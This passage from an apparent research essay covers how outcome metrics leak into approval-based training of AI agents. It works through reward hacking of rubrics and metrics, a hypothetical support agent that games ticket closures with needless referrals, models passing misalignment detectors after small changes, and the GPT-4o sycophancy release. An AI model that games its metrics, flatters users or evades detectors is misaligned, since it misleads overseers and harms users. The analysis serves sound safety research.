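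Sometimes developers can't explain a result. They might find that customers reopen fewer tickets when the agent writes short messages. Short messages may be clearer, or easy problems may need fewer words. Under a strict separation, the developers have to wait until someone understands the effect before they can adopt the criterion. If short messages do help, keeping the separation means the company loses some task success in the meantime, and it may lose it permanently if nobody ever works out why they help.

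### Criteria drift

A company probably can't avoid all these judgements by writing a good rubric at the start and never changing it. The best evidence comes from a small study of people grading a language model's output. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) recruited nine practitioners who had built products with language models. They gave them EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and picks automatic checks that agree with those grades. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to devise checks for a model that had picked out well-known people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets.

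Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to suit the model's output. Two of them, for example, had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant had to rethink a rule about hashtags after finding that some answers dropped the symbol but kept the name. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

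The participants had to grade answers to find out what their criteria were, even though grading required criteria. The two who graded some answers before choosing criteria found this very useful. One who had not done so wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues doubted that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the participants were adapting them to the behaviour of a particular model, and a new model would behave differently. They compared this to teachers, who often update a grading rubric as they discover which errors their students make. On this view, an approval rubric also needs some revision, because a team that forbids it will keep scoring a new agent on the mistakes its predecessor made.

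The study was limited to nine experienced developers and one short task. Most of them had no time to revise more than once, and nobody put the checks into use. The participants also graded finished answers rather than an agent's steps.

They saw outputs but were not told whether an answer had later proved useful. Reading what the agent did can therefore reveal much of the need for revision, even without any measure of how it turned out. Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer is close to a repair. The change from "all" to "most" is more doubtful, because it may either correct a rule that was too strict or lower the standard to whatever the model manages. The criterion has begun to change to match the agent's behavior, though this isn't a fit in the sense used here because no metric is involved. Asking for a reason helps in this case too. "Some useful entities are not proper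 nouns" is a reason to relax the rule, but "the model keeps breaking it" is not.

### Step scores computed from results

Developers have also built training methods in which results shape the scoring automatically. In mathematics, they can compute the score of each step from final answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, they had a second model complete the solution eight times from that point. They considered two kinds of label:

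$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any completion is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of correct completions}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of completions. They trained a reward model on the hard labels and used it to reward individual steps. The accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. With a reward model that judged only whole solutions, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

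The researchers also labelled 160 steps by hand. With four completions, the hard labels were right for 86% of these steps. Accuracy fell as the number of completions rose, because a wrong step had more chances of a lucky recovery. If one completion in ten recovers from a certain mistake, the mistake passes as a good step 34% of the time with four completions and 57% with eight.

Farquhar and colleagues list this among the methods that MONA rules out. In mathematics the risk is fairly small, since a correct final answer is close to what the developer wants. On support tickets, the same calculation would measure how often a ticket stays closed after each step and would label referrals as good.

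A medical system described in *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) combines process and outcome for the opposite reason. Its designers wanted to stop the agent from getting high ratings from a judge model with fluent but unfounded reasoning. The judge, which is given the correct answer, rates the agent's main insight about a case on how specific its evidence is, how logically it proceeds, how well it supports the answer and how complete it is. A further reward favours a highly rated insight only if the agent's final answer is also correct, and penalises it otherwise.

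MONA leaves that problem open, because an agent can impress an overseer in a single step. Checking step scores against outcomes helps only if the outcome measure, such as an answer key, is harder to game than the overseer's judgment. It would make things worse for the support company, whose overseers can recognise pointless referrals that its metric doesn't detect.

### Critics and rubrics that change during training

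Results can also affect scores by changing the judge. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI did this with its language model Kimi K2. A program can check the model's results on some training tasks, such as mathematics and coding, but not on others, such as creative writing. On tasks that a program can't check, Kimi K2 acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its answers using three sets of rubrics: core rubrics that express the company's values, prescriptive rubrics meant to eliminate reward hacking, and rubrics that the company's data team wrote for particular instructions.

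During training, Moonshot continuously updates this critic using the model's attempts at the checkable tasks. The company says this distils objective performance signals into the critic and grounds its more subjective judgements in results. Kimi's website adds that the updates keep the critic accurate on the latest version of the model. They can change how the critic applies the rubrics even if the rubrics stay the same.

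How much this weakens a separation depends on which results the critic is trained on. A critic trained on mathematics problems cannot learn that referred customers reopen fewer tickets. But if the company counted "ticket not reopened" as a checkable result and updated its critic on it, the critic could learn to favour referrals without anyone writing a line about them. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains an agent and its critic together from one external reward model, similarly warns that if the reward is biased or incomplete, the critic may learn the evaluator's quirks and the agent may inherit them.

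Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, changed the rubric itself while training an agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model ran a web search for each question and wrote some permanent criteria. At every training step, it read several of the agent's new answers, along with the searches behind them, and wrote further criteria. Positive criteria rewarded strengths or new knowledge that the rubric did not yet cover, and negative ones penalized bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to score well on citation accuracy.

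The researchers kept the rubric short by dropping every criterion on which all answers scored the same and keeping those on which scores varied most. They did not consider task success when choosing criteria. The evolving rubric raised the average benchmark score by up to two points compared with the permanent criteria alone, and the gap widened as training went on.

This is useful evidence that developers can constantly revise a rubric, and gain from it, without selecting criteria by measured success. But the selection keeps any criterion on which answers differ, even if there is no good reason for it. A line about referrals would stay in the support company's rubric as long as some of the agent's replies contained a referral and others did not. The researchers also used benchmark results in the outer loop, as most researchers do. They trained the agent for 500 steps with each of three kinds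 of fixed rubric. The average results were 54.8 for one general rubric, 55.6 for rubrics written without a search and 56.7 for rubrics written after one. There is also an obvious reason to expect the last kind to work best here, since a judge can check facts better when it has looked them up.

Only the MONA researchers set out to keep outcomes from influencing step scores. The *Math-Shepherd* team wanted to avoid the cost of human annotation, Moonshot wanted its critic to learn from results, and the *DR Tulu* team scored final answers and had no separate approval for steps. These other systems show that letting results shape the scoring is a normal and often successful way to improve a model, which a team that keeps outcomes and step scores separate would have to give up. They don't show that developers break such a rule once they have adopted it, because these teams never adopted one.

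### Reward hacking under rubrics

A revised rubric can also fail because the agent learns to satisfy its wording. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. A judge model scored each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. The judge was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

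Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria for which the agent had newly gained credit that all three models on their reference panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied what the criterion required, or dealt with roughly the right topic.

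The second problem lay in the rubrics, and a better judge did not solve it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

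The researchers suspect that the makeup of the rubrics caused the poor results. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the agent satisfied more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether different weights would have helped. They also trained each configuration only once, and their panel consists of models that may share blind spots with the training judge.

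The finding still bears on how a team should revise its rubric. After a failure, a team may add another thing the agent should do, because a missing item is easier to name than all the ways a reply can go wrong. The company added its referral line this way, and the agent can satisfy it with one polite sentence. The team could instead deduct credit when the agent closes a ticket while the customer's question is still open. Any overseer would accept the reason for that criterion, and the agent can't meet it by adding a sentence about the chat.

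Other work from 2026 looks for such weaknesses by testing the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases, which lets them reproduce hacking reliably and identify when it begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger model from a different family every 20 steps and tracks how many criteria only the training judge marks as met. It also leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step to make hacking harder. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

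None of these comparisons requires a task success metric. A team can use them to collect failures and test repairs while the rubric's writers know nothing about the results. But they work only where the second judge notices something the first missed. If both judges consider a referral polite, it will pass every test.

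## Choose between checkpoints when task success is measured

Suppose the support company keeps the same rubric and overseers, saves eight checkpoints, tests each on 1,000 tickets and releases the one that closes the largest share. The checkpoints differ partly by chance, because during training the agent samples different replies, receives tickets in a different order and picks up habits that the approval score neither rewards nor punishes. The company is therefore choosing which agent to release by ticket results, even though those results were never part of the reward.

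### How much information a choice carries

A choice among $n$ checkpoints carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, because a developer can record it as a number from 1 to $n$. One choice among eight carries at most 3 bits, and ten rounds of such choices carry at most 30. By comparison, a list of which of 1,000 tickets customers reopened can hold up to 1,000 bits, and ordinary reinforcement learning can use all of it.

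Each bit can at most double the chance that the released agent has some particular behaviour. The chosen checkpoint can only have the behaviour if at least one of the candidates does. If each candidate has it with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{chosen checkpoint has it}) \le n\,p = 2^{\log_2 n}\,p$$

Choosing once among eight candidates can therefore raise the chance of a hack from one in a million to at most eight in a million. This is an advantage over training, which can build up a behaviour that the original model almost never showed.

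The advantage shrinks over many rounds. If the company trains eight new checkpoints from each winner, ten rounds can multiply the probability by as much as $8^{10}$, or about a billion. The increase reaches that limit only if every stage on the way to the hack already raises the metric, so it is usually much smaller.

A few bits also matter when training already produces the hack fairly often. If the hack has a 10% probability, making it certain takes a factor of ten, or only 3.3 bits. This is far less than it would take to specify the referral trick from scratch, because a language model can already refer a customer politely and the developers only have to pick the checkpoint that does it most.

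Some of the difference between checkpoints' measured success rates is luck. With 1,000 tickets and a true success rate of 62%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the top scorer among eight equally good checkpoints will, on average, look about two points better than it is. This noise makes selection less likely to favor a checkpoint that hacks the metric, but the risk remains. A checkpoint that makes ten more referrals per hundred tickets, which adds 2.3 points to the metric, would score higher than seven otherwise equal checkpoints a little over half the time, compared with one time in eight if the company chose at random.

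### Eight checkpoints and a screening test

Suppose each of the eight checkpoints has a 10% chance of hacking, independently of the others, and a checkpoint that hacks always scores higher than one that doesn't. The company then releases a hacking agent unless all eight are honest:

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

The figure would be 34% with four checkpoints and 81% with sixteen. A developer who saves more checkpoints to get a better agent also has more chances to pick a checkpoint that hacks.

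Now suppose the company screens the checkpoints before it looks at the metric, using a test that catches 90% of hacks. Overseers might read a sample of conversations from each checkpoint and reject any that sends customers to the chat without a reason. Each checkpoint now has a 1% chance of hacking and passing the test, so the chance of releasing a hack falls to

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 8\%$$

False alarms do little harm here. If the test also rejects one honest checkpoint in ten, the company will almost always have several left to choose from.

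| Chance of releasing a hack | Choose at random | Choose by the metric |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 10% | 57% |
| Screening that catches 90% of hacks | 1% | 8% |

Screening helps a great deal in both columns, but choosing by the metric then favors hacks that the test missed. Only about one in ninety checkpoints that pass the test is a hack, and choosing among them by the metric is about seven times as likely to release a hack as choosing at random.

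These figures assume that checkpoints are independent, but those from one training run are not, because a habit that the agent has learned by one checkpoint often persists in the next. In the extreme case, either all eight hack or none does. The chance of releasing a hack is then 10% however the company chooses, and saving more checkpoints adds no risk, but screening becomes less useful. If the test's errors are independent across checkpoints, at least one of eight hacking checkpoints will pass 57% of the time, which leaves an overall risk of about 6%.

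Separate training runs also share a metric and the team that built them. Suppose half of all projects never produce a hack, and in the other half each checkpoint has a 20% chance of hacking. The average chance per checkpoint is still 10%. Without screening, the company releases a hack in 42% of all projects, but in 83% of those where hacking is possible, and it won't know which kind of project it has.

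The test can also miss more of the hacks that score best on the metric, and choosing checkpoints by that metric favors those hacks. The 90% catch rate applies to hacks in general. A referral that sounds helpful enough to keep customers from reopening the ticket probably also sounds helpful to the overseer reading it. If the test catches only half of these hacks, the chance of releasing one rises from 8% to 34%. Repeated use weakens a test further, as developers learn which changes get past it.

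### Population-based training

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reported the founding experiment on this problem, which added selection to learners that were supposed to ignore the future. The paper studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. For instance, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The support agent's referrals work similarly.

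The researchers call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't, and they asked whether a change in the training procedure could reveal it. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, including what they have learned, and then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In effect, it automatically chooses between checkpoints and continues training from the best-scoring ones.

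Their tests were deliberately simple, so that a learner with a revealed incentive would almost certainly act on it. In the supervised learning test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. A learner fails the test if it accepts the larger error now to reduce the later one.

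The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The discount factor was set to zero, so training counted only the current reward. A myopic agent should therefore defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because cooperation here stands for any preparation for later reward that the developers meant to exclude.

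The ordinary algorithms almost always passed both tests without selection. Adding population-based training often made them fail, even though neither the loss nor the reward had changed. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, failures were more common in the larger ones, which contain more exceptional learners. Failures also became more common with shorter intervals between rounds of selection, which allow more rounds.

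In the prisoner's dilemma this happened even when selection followed every step and used only the latest reward. A steady cooperator earns 0 at that step and a steady defector −0.5, because the latest reward partly depends on the previous move. A cooperator that switches to defecting gets 0.5 once and then earns less than a steady cooperator. Selection can therefore favour preparation without measuring anything over a long period, because agents that prepared earlier are in a better position when they are measured. A checkpoint that has spent a week sending customers to the chat has the same advantage.

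To separate this effect from ordinary long-range optimisation, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than one. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience, without any selection. The agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last move, so its estimate for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation. This failure required a special starting condition, including one artificial memory of defecting, and the agent always learned to defect without that condition. But the failure persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps, so a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

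#### Context swapping and the recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy: the learners rotate through copies of the environment, so an agent that cooperates benefits whichever rival arrives next instead of itself. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. The main exception was the smallest population with the shortest interval, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

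The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. They trained 20 recommenders at a time, selected on accuracy every ten steps, and ran 20 trials with and without selection. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of users faster, until one type usually dominated after a few hundred steps.

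Some of that change would have happened anyway, because the simulation lets every recommendation influence users, so the comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. Users changed less with selection than with ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and more only when it was above 60%. The result also required the mix of users to change faster than their interests. In this simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. As the copies grew less alike, a recommender that moved between them met audiences that required different behaviour, and without selection the swapping mainly made learning harder.

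Context swapping would be awkward for the support company too, because a referral and its benefit fall within the same ticket. The company would have to pass tickets from one checkpoint to another midway and credit only the checkpoint that closed them.

Nobody appears to have published a full replication of these tests. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners playing against themselves can learn a cooperative strategy under broad conditions, which makes the Q-learning failures less surprising. However, they used a different game and did not study selection. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, reinforcement learning moved a large language model, Kimi K2.6, toward causal decision theory, which recommends defecting against a copy of oneself. One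 would expect this if no selection among whole agents counteracts it.

Picking one of eight checkpoints each month is much weaker selection than having a population of 1,000 compete every few steps. Judging by the researchers' tests, small populations and long intervals are fairly safe. But in both tests, training discouraged the unwanted behaviour at every step, so selection had to keep overcoming that pressure. The support company's overseers may be indifferent to a polite referral, in which case training does nothing to remove the habit between choices.

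### Selecting with a detector and training on it

Some alignment researchers think more favorably of selection. Their argument is about detectors, which test whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose developers have many ideas for training a model, and only 10% of them produce an aligned one. Their detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

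If the developers make passing the test part of the training objective, training will probably find that small change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a given model is aligned stays at about 10%. If they instead train without the test, discard any model that fails and start again with another idea, the first model to pass is aligned with probability

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

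This takes between five and six attempts on average. The test remains informative because the developers only sample models and never train one to pass. Farquhar and colleagues liken training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. They add that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, generally needs less data than evolutionary selection. This suggests that gradient descent can exert much stronger pressure than selection does.

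The 50% depends on each idea having an independent chance of success. Ideas from the same researchers, based on the same theories and data, tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%. If one model failed before it, the probability is only 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works. Developers who keep trying will always get a model that passes eventually, and overall it will be aligned 10% of the time, the same as without the test.

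Real developers also try variations on the attempts that scored well, rather than drawing ideas at random. They usually want the highest score they can get, which puts more selection pressure on the test than requiring only a pass. The more they use the last attempt's scores to choose the next attempt, the more the search resembles training. Machine learning practice is somewhat reassuring, because developers routinely choose models by their scores on validation data kept out of training, and overfitting to those data is usually much milder than overfitting to the training data.

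Training on the test can sometimes be the better choice. Early in training, while a model is too weak to pass the test by deception, rewarding it for passing may make it more likely to turn out aligned. If that raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would do better than the 50% they got from selection, even if the test no longer distinguished good models from bad ones. Which approach is better depends on how much training on the test improves the models and how much less reliable it makes the test.

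### When the selecting metric is task success

The case for selection relies on a detector that good models pass more often than bad ones. With a task success metric the relation can be reversed. Suppose 10% of the support company's checkpoints hack. Those that hack reach the 75% target nine times out of ten, and the honest ones reach it one time in ten. Among checkpoints that reach the target, the share that hack is

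$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

By the same calculation as before, the share of bad agents now rises from 10% to 50%. The developers have not pushed any agent toward the hack, but pure sampling does not protect them from this increase.

If honest and hacking checkpoints reached the target equally often, the share of hacks would remain 10%. If hacks were rarer or honest work more successful, most of the agents above the target could be good. Selecting by task success is reasonable when developers know that closed tickets usually mean solved problems. The support company's developers did not know this, and their high target made it harder to succeed honestly.

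The company can still use the metric in ways that convey less information. It could set a minimum score low enough to reject only clearly broken checkpoints, and ignore how the rest rank. If seven of the eight pass and the company picks one of them at random, no behaviour becomes more than 8/7 times as likely (a 14% increase). Choosing the top-ranked of all eight can make a behaviour eight times as likely. Instead of picking at random, the company could have overseers score each remaining checkpoint on new tickets without seeing the results, and release the one they rate highest.

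That choice may miss the better checkpoint when checkpoints differ in how many problems they solve and overseers can't tell. It also depends on the overseers' weaknesses, so an agent that flatters them may be selected. But unlike the metric, overseers can reject a pointless referral.

The starting point for the next round of training also matters. If the company starts from the selected checkpoint, the next eight checkpoints all begin with the agent's referral habit. If it instead trains again from the original model, a bad choice affects only one release, though the developers may still carry the lesson over by hand, for example by studying why the winner did well and refitting the rubric to match.

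### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, user metrics conflicted with expert judgement. The released version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different training recipes. They kept a handful that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations and tried these on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told the journalists that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

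The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, and one member said it felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI confirms the outline of this account. Its evaluations generally looked good and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

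The eight-checkpoint example helps explain why OpenAI's screening failed. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, so their catch rate for that fault was close to zero. That left only the testers' impressions to counter a user trial that could favour a flattering model. The testers had noticed the problem, but some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly listed sycophancy as a finding.

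OpenAI was choosing which finished model to release, and it was not using approval-based training. The update also put outcomes directly into the reward by adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. The published accounts don't show how much of the flattery came from training rather than from choosing HH over the other candidates. The case is good evidence that a company will let a success metric override expert doubts, but weaker evidence about how far selection alone can change a model.

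An earlier checkpoint is a safe fallback only if it does not already have the fault. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version, called GG, on Monday. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company still chose GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

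The user trial probably measured a real preference. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day and that some protested, partly because they found its successor cold. A larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the flattery was good for anyone.

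After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. Expert testers' doubts would then count before the company compares candidates by popularity. The post-mortem does not specify how serious a doubt has to be, and the company will still have to weigh testers' vague impression that a model feels off against a precise figure for how many users came back.

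## Decide what overseers are told and shown

Even a company that never edits its rubric and picks its checkpoints at random has to brief its overseers. It must decide whether the scoring screen shows how a ticket ended, which old tickets to use as examples, what to tell overseers to value, and how managers will judge the overseers' work. If the overseer is a judge model, nearly all of this is in its prompt. Developers who are unhappy with a round of training can change any of it in an afternoon without editing the rubric.

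### Instructions under a fixed rubric

Suppose overseers use the support company's rubric to score, from 0 to 10, how far a step "helps the customer toward a resolution". They have read this as the chance that the step leads to a solution. The developers, who know how many tickets customers reopened, now add to the guidance that overseers should prefer plans that get finished. Overseers start to give the chance that a step will close the ticket as much weight as the chance that it leads to a solution. On one difficult ticket, their scores might change as follows.

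| Step | Leads to a solution | Brings the ticket to an end | Score before the note | Score after the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the error message | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Refer the customer to the chat | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

If overseers give finishing a weight of $w$, the question scores $6 - w$ and the referral $3 + 6w$, so the referral scores higher once $w$ exceeds 3/7 (about 43%). The overseers have not seen any results, but the 62% still affected their scores through one sentence of guidance written by people who had seen it. Hiding results from overseers therefore does little good if the people who write their guidance know the results and write with them in mind.

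The same note could fix a flaw in the approval criteria. An agent that starts three diagnoses and completes none wastes the customer's time, and an overseer would accept that reason without any figures. But "finished" can mean a working fix or a closed ticket. Changing the note to "Prefer plans that the agent can carry through to a working fix" keeps the reason and removes the ambiguity.

*MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026), for example, tests customer-service agents and uses a judge model to decide whether the agent resolved each task. The original instruction accepted a transfer to a human "only if absolutely necessary", and the judge reached different verdicts from one run to the next. The researchers added that some telecom problems, such as a locked SIM card, require a transfer. This settled two of the disputed cases, but the judge still gave split verdicts in three. The change would count as a repair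 because anyone can check the new rule against a phone company's procedures. The remaining splits show that rewording an instruction gives developers only loose control over a judge.

Instructions can also change how criteria combine into an overall score. *SPLICE* (2026) describes an automatic search for better prompts, applied to a judge that rates answers on five criteria and then overall. The hand-written prompt treated the criteria alike. The search produced a prompt that marked two of them "descriptive only", so low scores on them no longer reduced the overall score. The new prompt also included a "default high" instruction. The judge still rated all five criteria, so comparing the lists of criteria would not have revealed these changes.

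### Outcome bias

Showing overseers how a ticket ended has a more direct effect. People rate the same decision higher when it turns out well than when it turns out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man survives a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. A matching case, placed well apart from the first, is the same except that he dies.

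The students rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average after a success. In 44% of the 140 matched pairs, they rated the decision that had succeeded higher, and in 9% they rated the one that had failed higher. Many of the equal ratings came from students who remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still favored decisions that had succeeded. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four showed a bias of between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

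A student might reasonably suspect that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, where the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants gave a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 a rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The difference averaged 9.9 points across all such pairs. Participants even rated a cautious choice higher when they learned that the rejected bet would have lost.

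Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. The entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* in FORRT's online atlas of replications records this as a successful replication and lists no other attempt.

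Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought outcomes should count. Their average answer to that question was above 4 out of 5 in every group. The 44 people who disagreed still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success than after a failure, an effect of 0.64 standard deviations with a wide confidence interval (0.21 to 1.08). An instruction to disregard results would therefore have to convince most people that outcomes shouldn't count, and even then a good part of the bias might remain. Neither study included a group that saw no outcome, so they don't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

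For training, the difference alone is enough to cause trouble. In the support company's first report, 81% of referred tickets stayed closed, compared with 58% of the others. If overseers see this result beside each step and a good result adds $\delta$ points to their score, referrals gain an average advantage of

$$\delta\,(0.81 - 0.58) = 0.23\,\delta$$

This bonus is about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale if we use the 1.1 points that Aiyer and colleagues measured, and about 0.17 if we use the 0.75 points for the 44 dissenters. It can arise even if no overseer believes that referrals help. The bonus varies from ticket to ticket, but training averages over thousands of scores, so a small, consistent advantage can determine which of two steps training favors when overseers otherwise rate them alike.

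Lay people judging one operation are a rough stand-in for trained overseers who score steps all day. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which senior medical staff showed less outcome bias, and other work that reduced the bias by drawing raters' attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they gave a rating. A company could ask overseers to write down what a step was meant to achieve before they score it. It could also measure its overseers' bias by having some of them rate the same steps without knowing the outcome.

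Baron and Hershey also explain when it is reasonable to use outcomes. A judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can learn something about it from the result, and anyone facing a series of similar decisions can learn how likely each outcome is. The first reason doesn't apply if overseers see everything the agent saw when it acted, including the account records it looked up. The second is a reason to study old tickets, but not to show an overseer how the ticket she is judging ended.

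### Examples chosen by result

Guidance for overseers usually includes worked examples. If the good ones come from tickets that stayed closed and the bad ones from tickets that customers reopened, overseers can infer that referrals are good support without being told. Of the company's 619 tickets that stayed closed, 138 (22%) contained a referral, compared with 32 of the 381 reopened tickets (8%). In a pack of 100 good and 100 bad examples, overseers would see about 22 referrals among the good and eight among the bad.

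Software can assemble such packs for judge models. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), researchers had people score 30 of an agent's answers, put 20 of them with their scores in the judge's prompt, and tested the judge on the other ten. Agreement with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The judge still differed from people about how complete an answer was, though cases of disagreement fell from seven to five. The labels here were human judgements, but the same software would also accept "reopened" and "not reopened" as labels.

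### Tuning a judge model's prompt

More ambitious tools rewrite the whole prompt. They start with a set of recorded cases $x_i$, each with a target $y_i$, and let the judge score them. A program measures how well the scores agree with the targets, and a second language model reads the disagreements and proposes new wording. The program then keeps the versions that agree better and repeats the process. In effect it searches for the prompt

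$$p^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_p \; \text{agreement}\big(J_p(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $J_p$ is the judge with prompt $p$. The SPLICE search did this with human ratings as the targets, and measured agreement by how similarly the judge and the people ranked the answers.

If the support company uses ticket results as the targets, the method makes the judge predict the company's metric. Suppose the tool measures agreement by squared error and the judge can tell tickets apart only by whether they contain a referral. The best-fitting scores are then 0.81 for tickets with a referral and 0.58 for tickets without one. These are measured values, so refitting the judge after every round would amount to the policy iteration described earlier, even if the rubric mentions only helpfulness.

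Tuning adds information about outcomes to the scores much faster than revising guidance by hand. A team might change a few lines after each round, and somebody has to think of and word each change. A search can try 100 prompts in a night, and no stage of it requires a reason that an overseer would accept. Choosing one prompt of 100 adds up to 6.6 bits, so a month of nightly choices adds up to about 200 bits, compared with at most 3 bits for a monthly choice among eight checkpoints.

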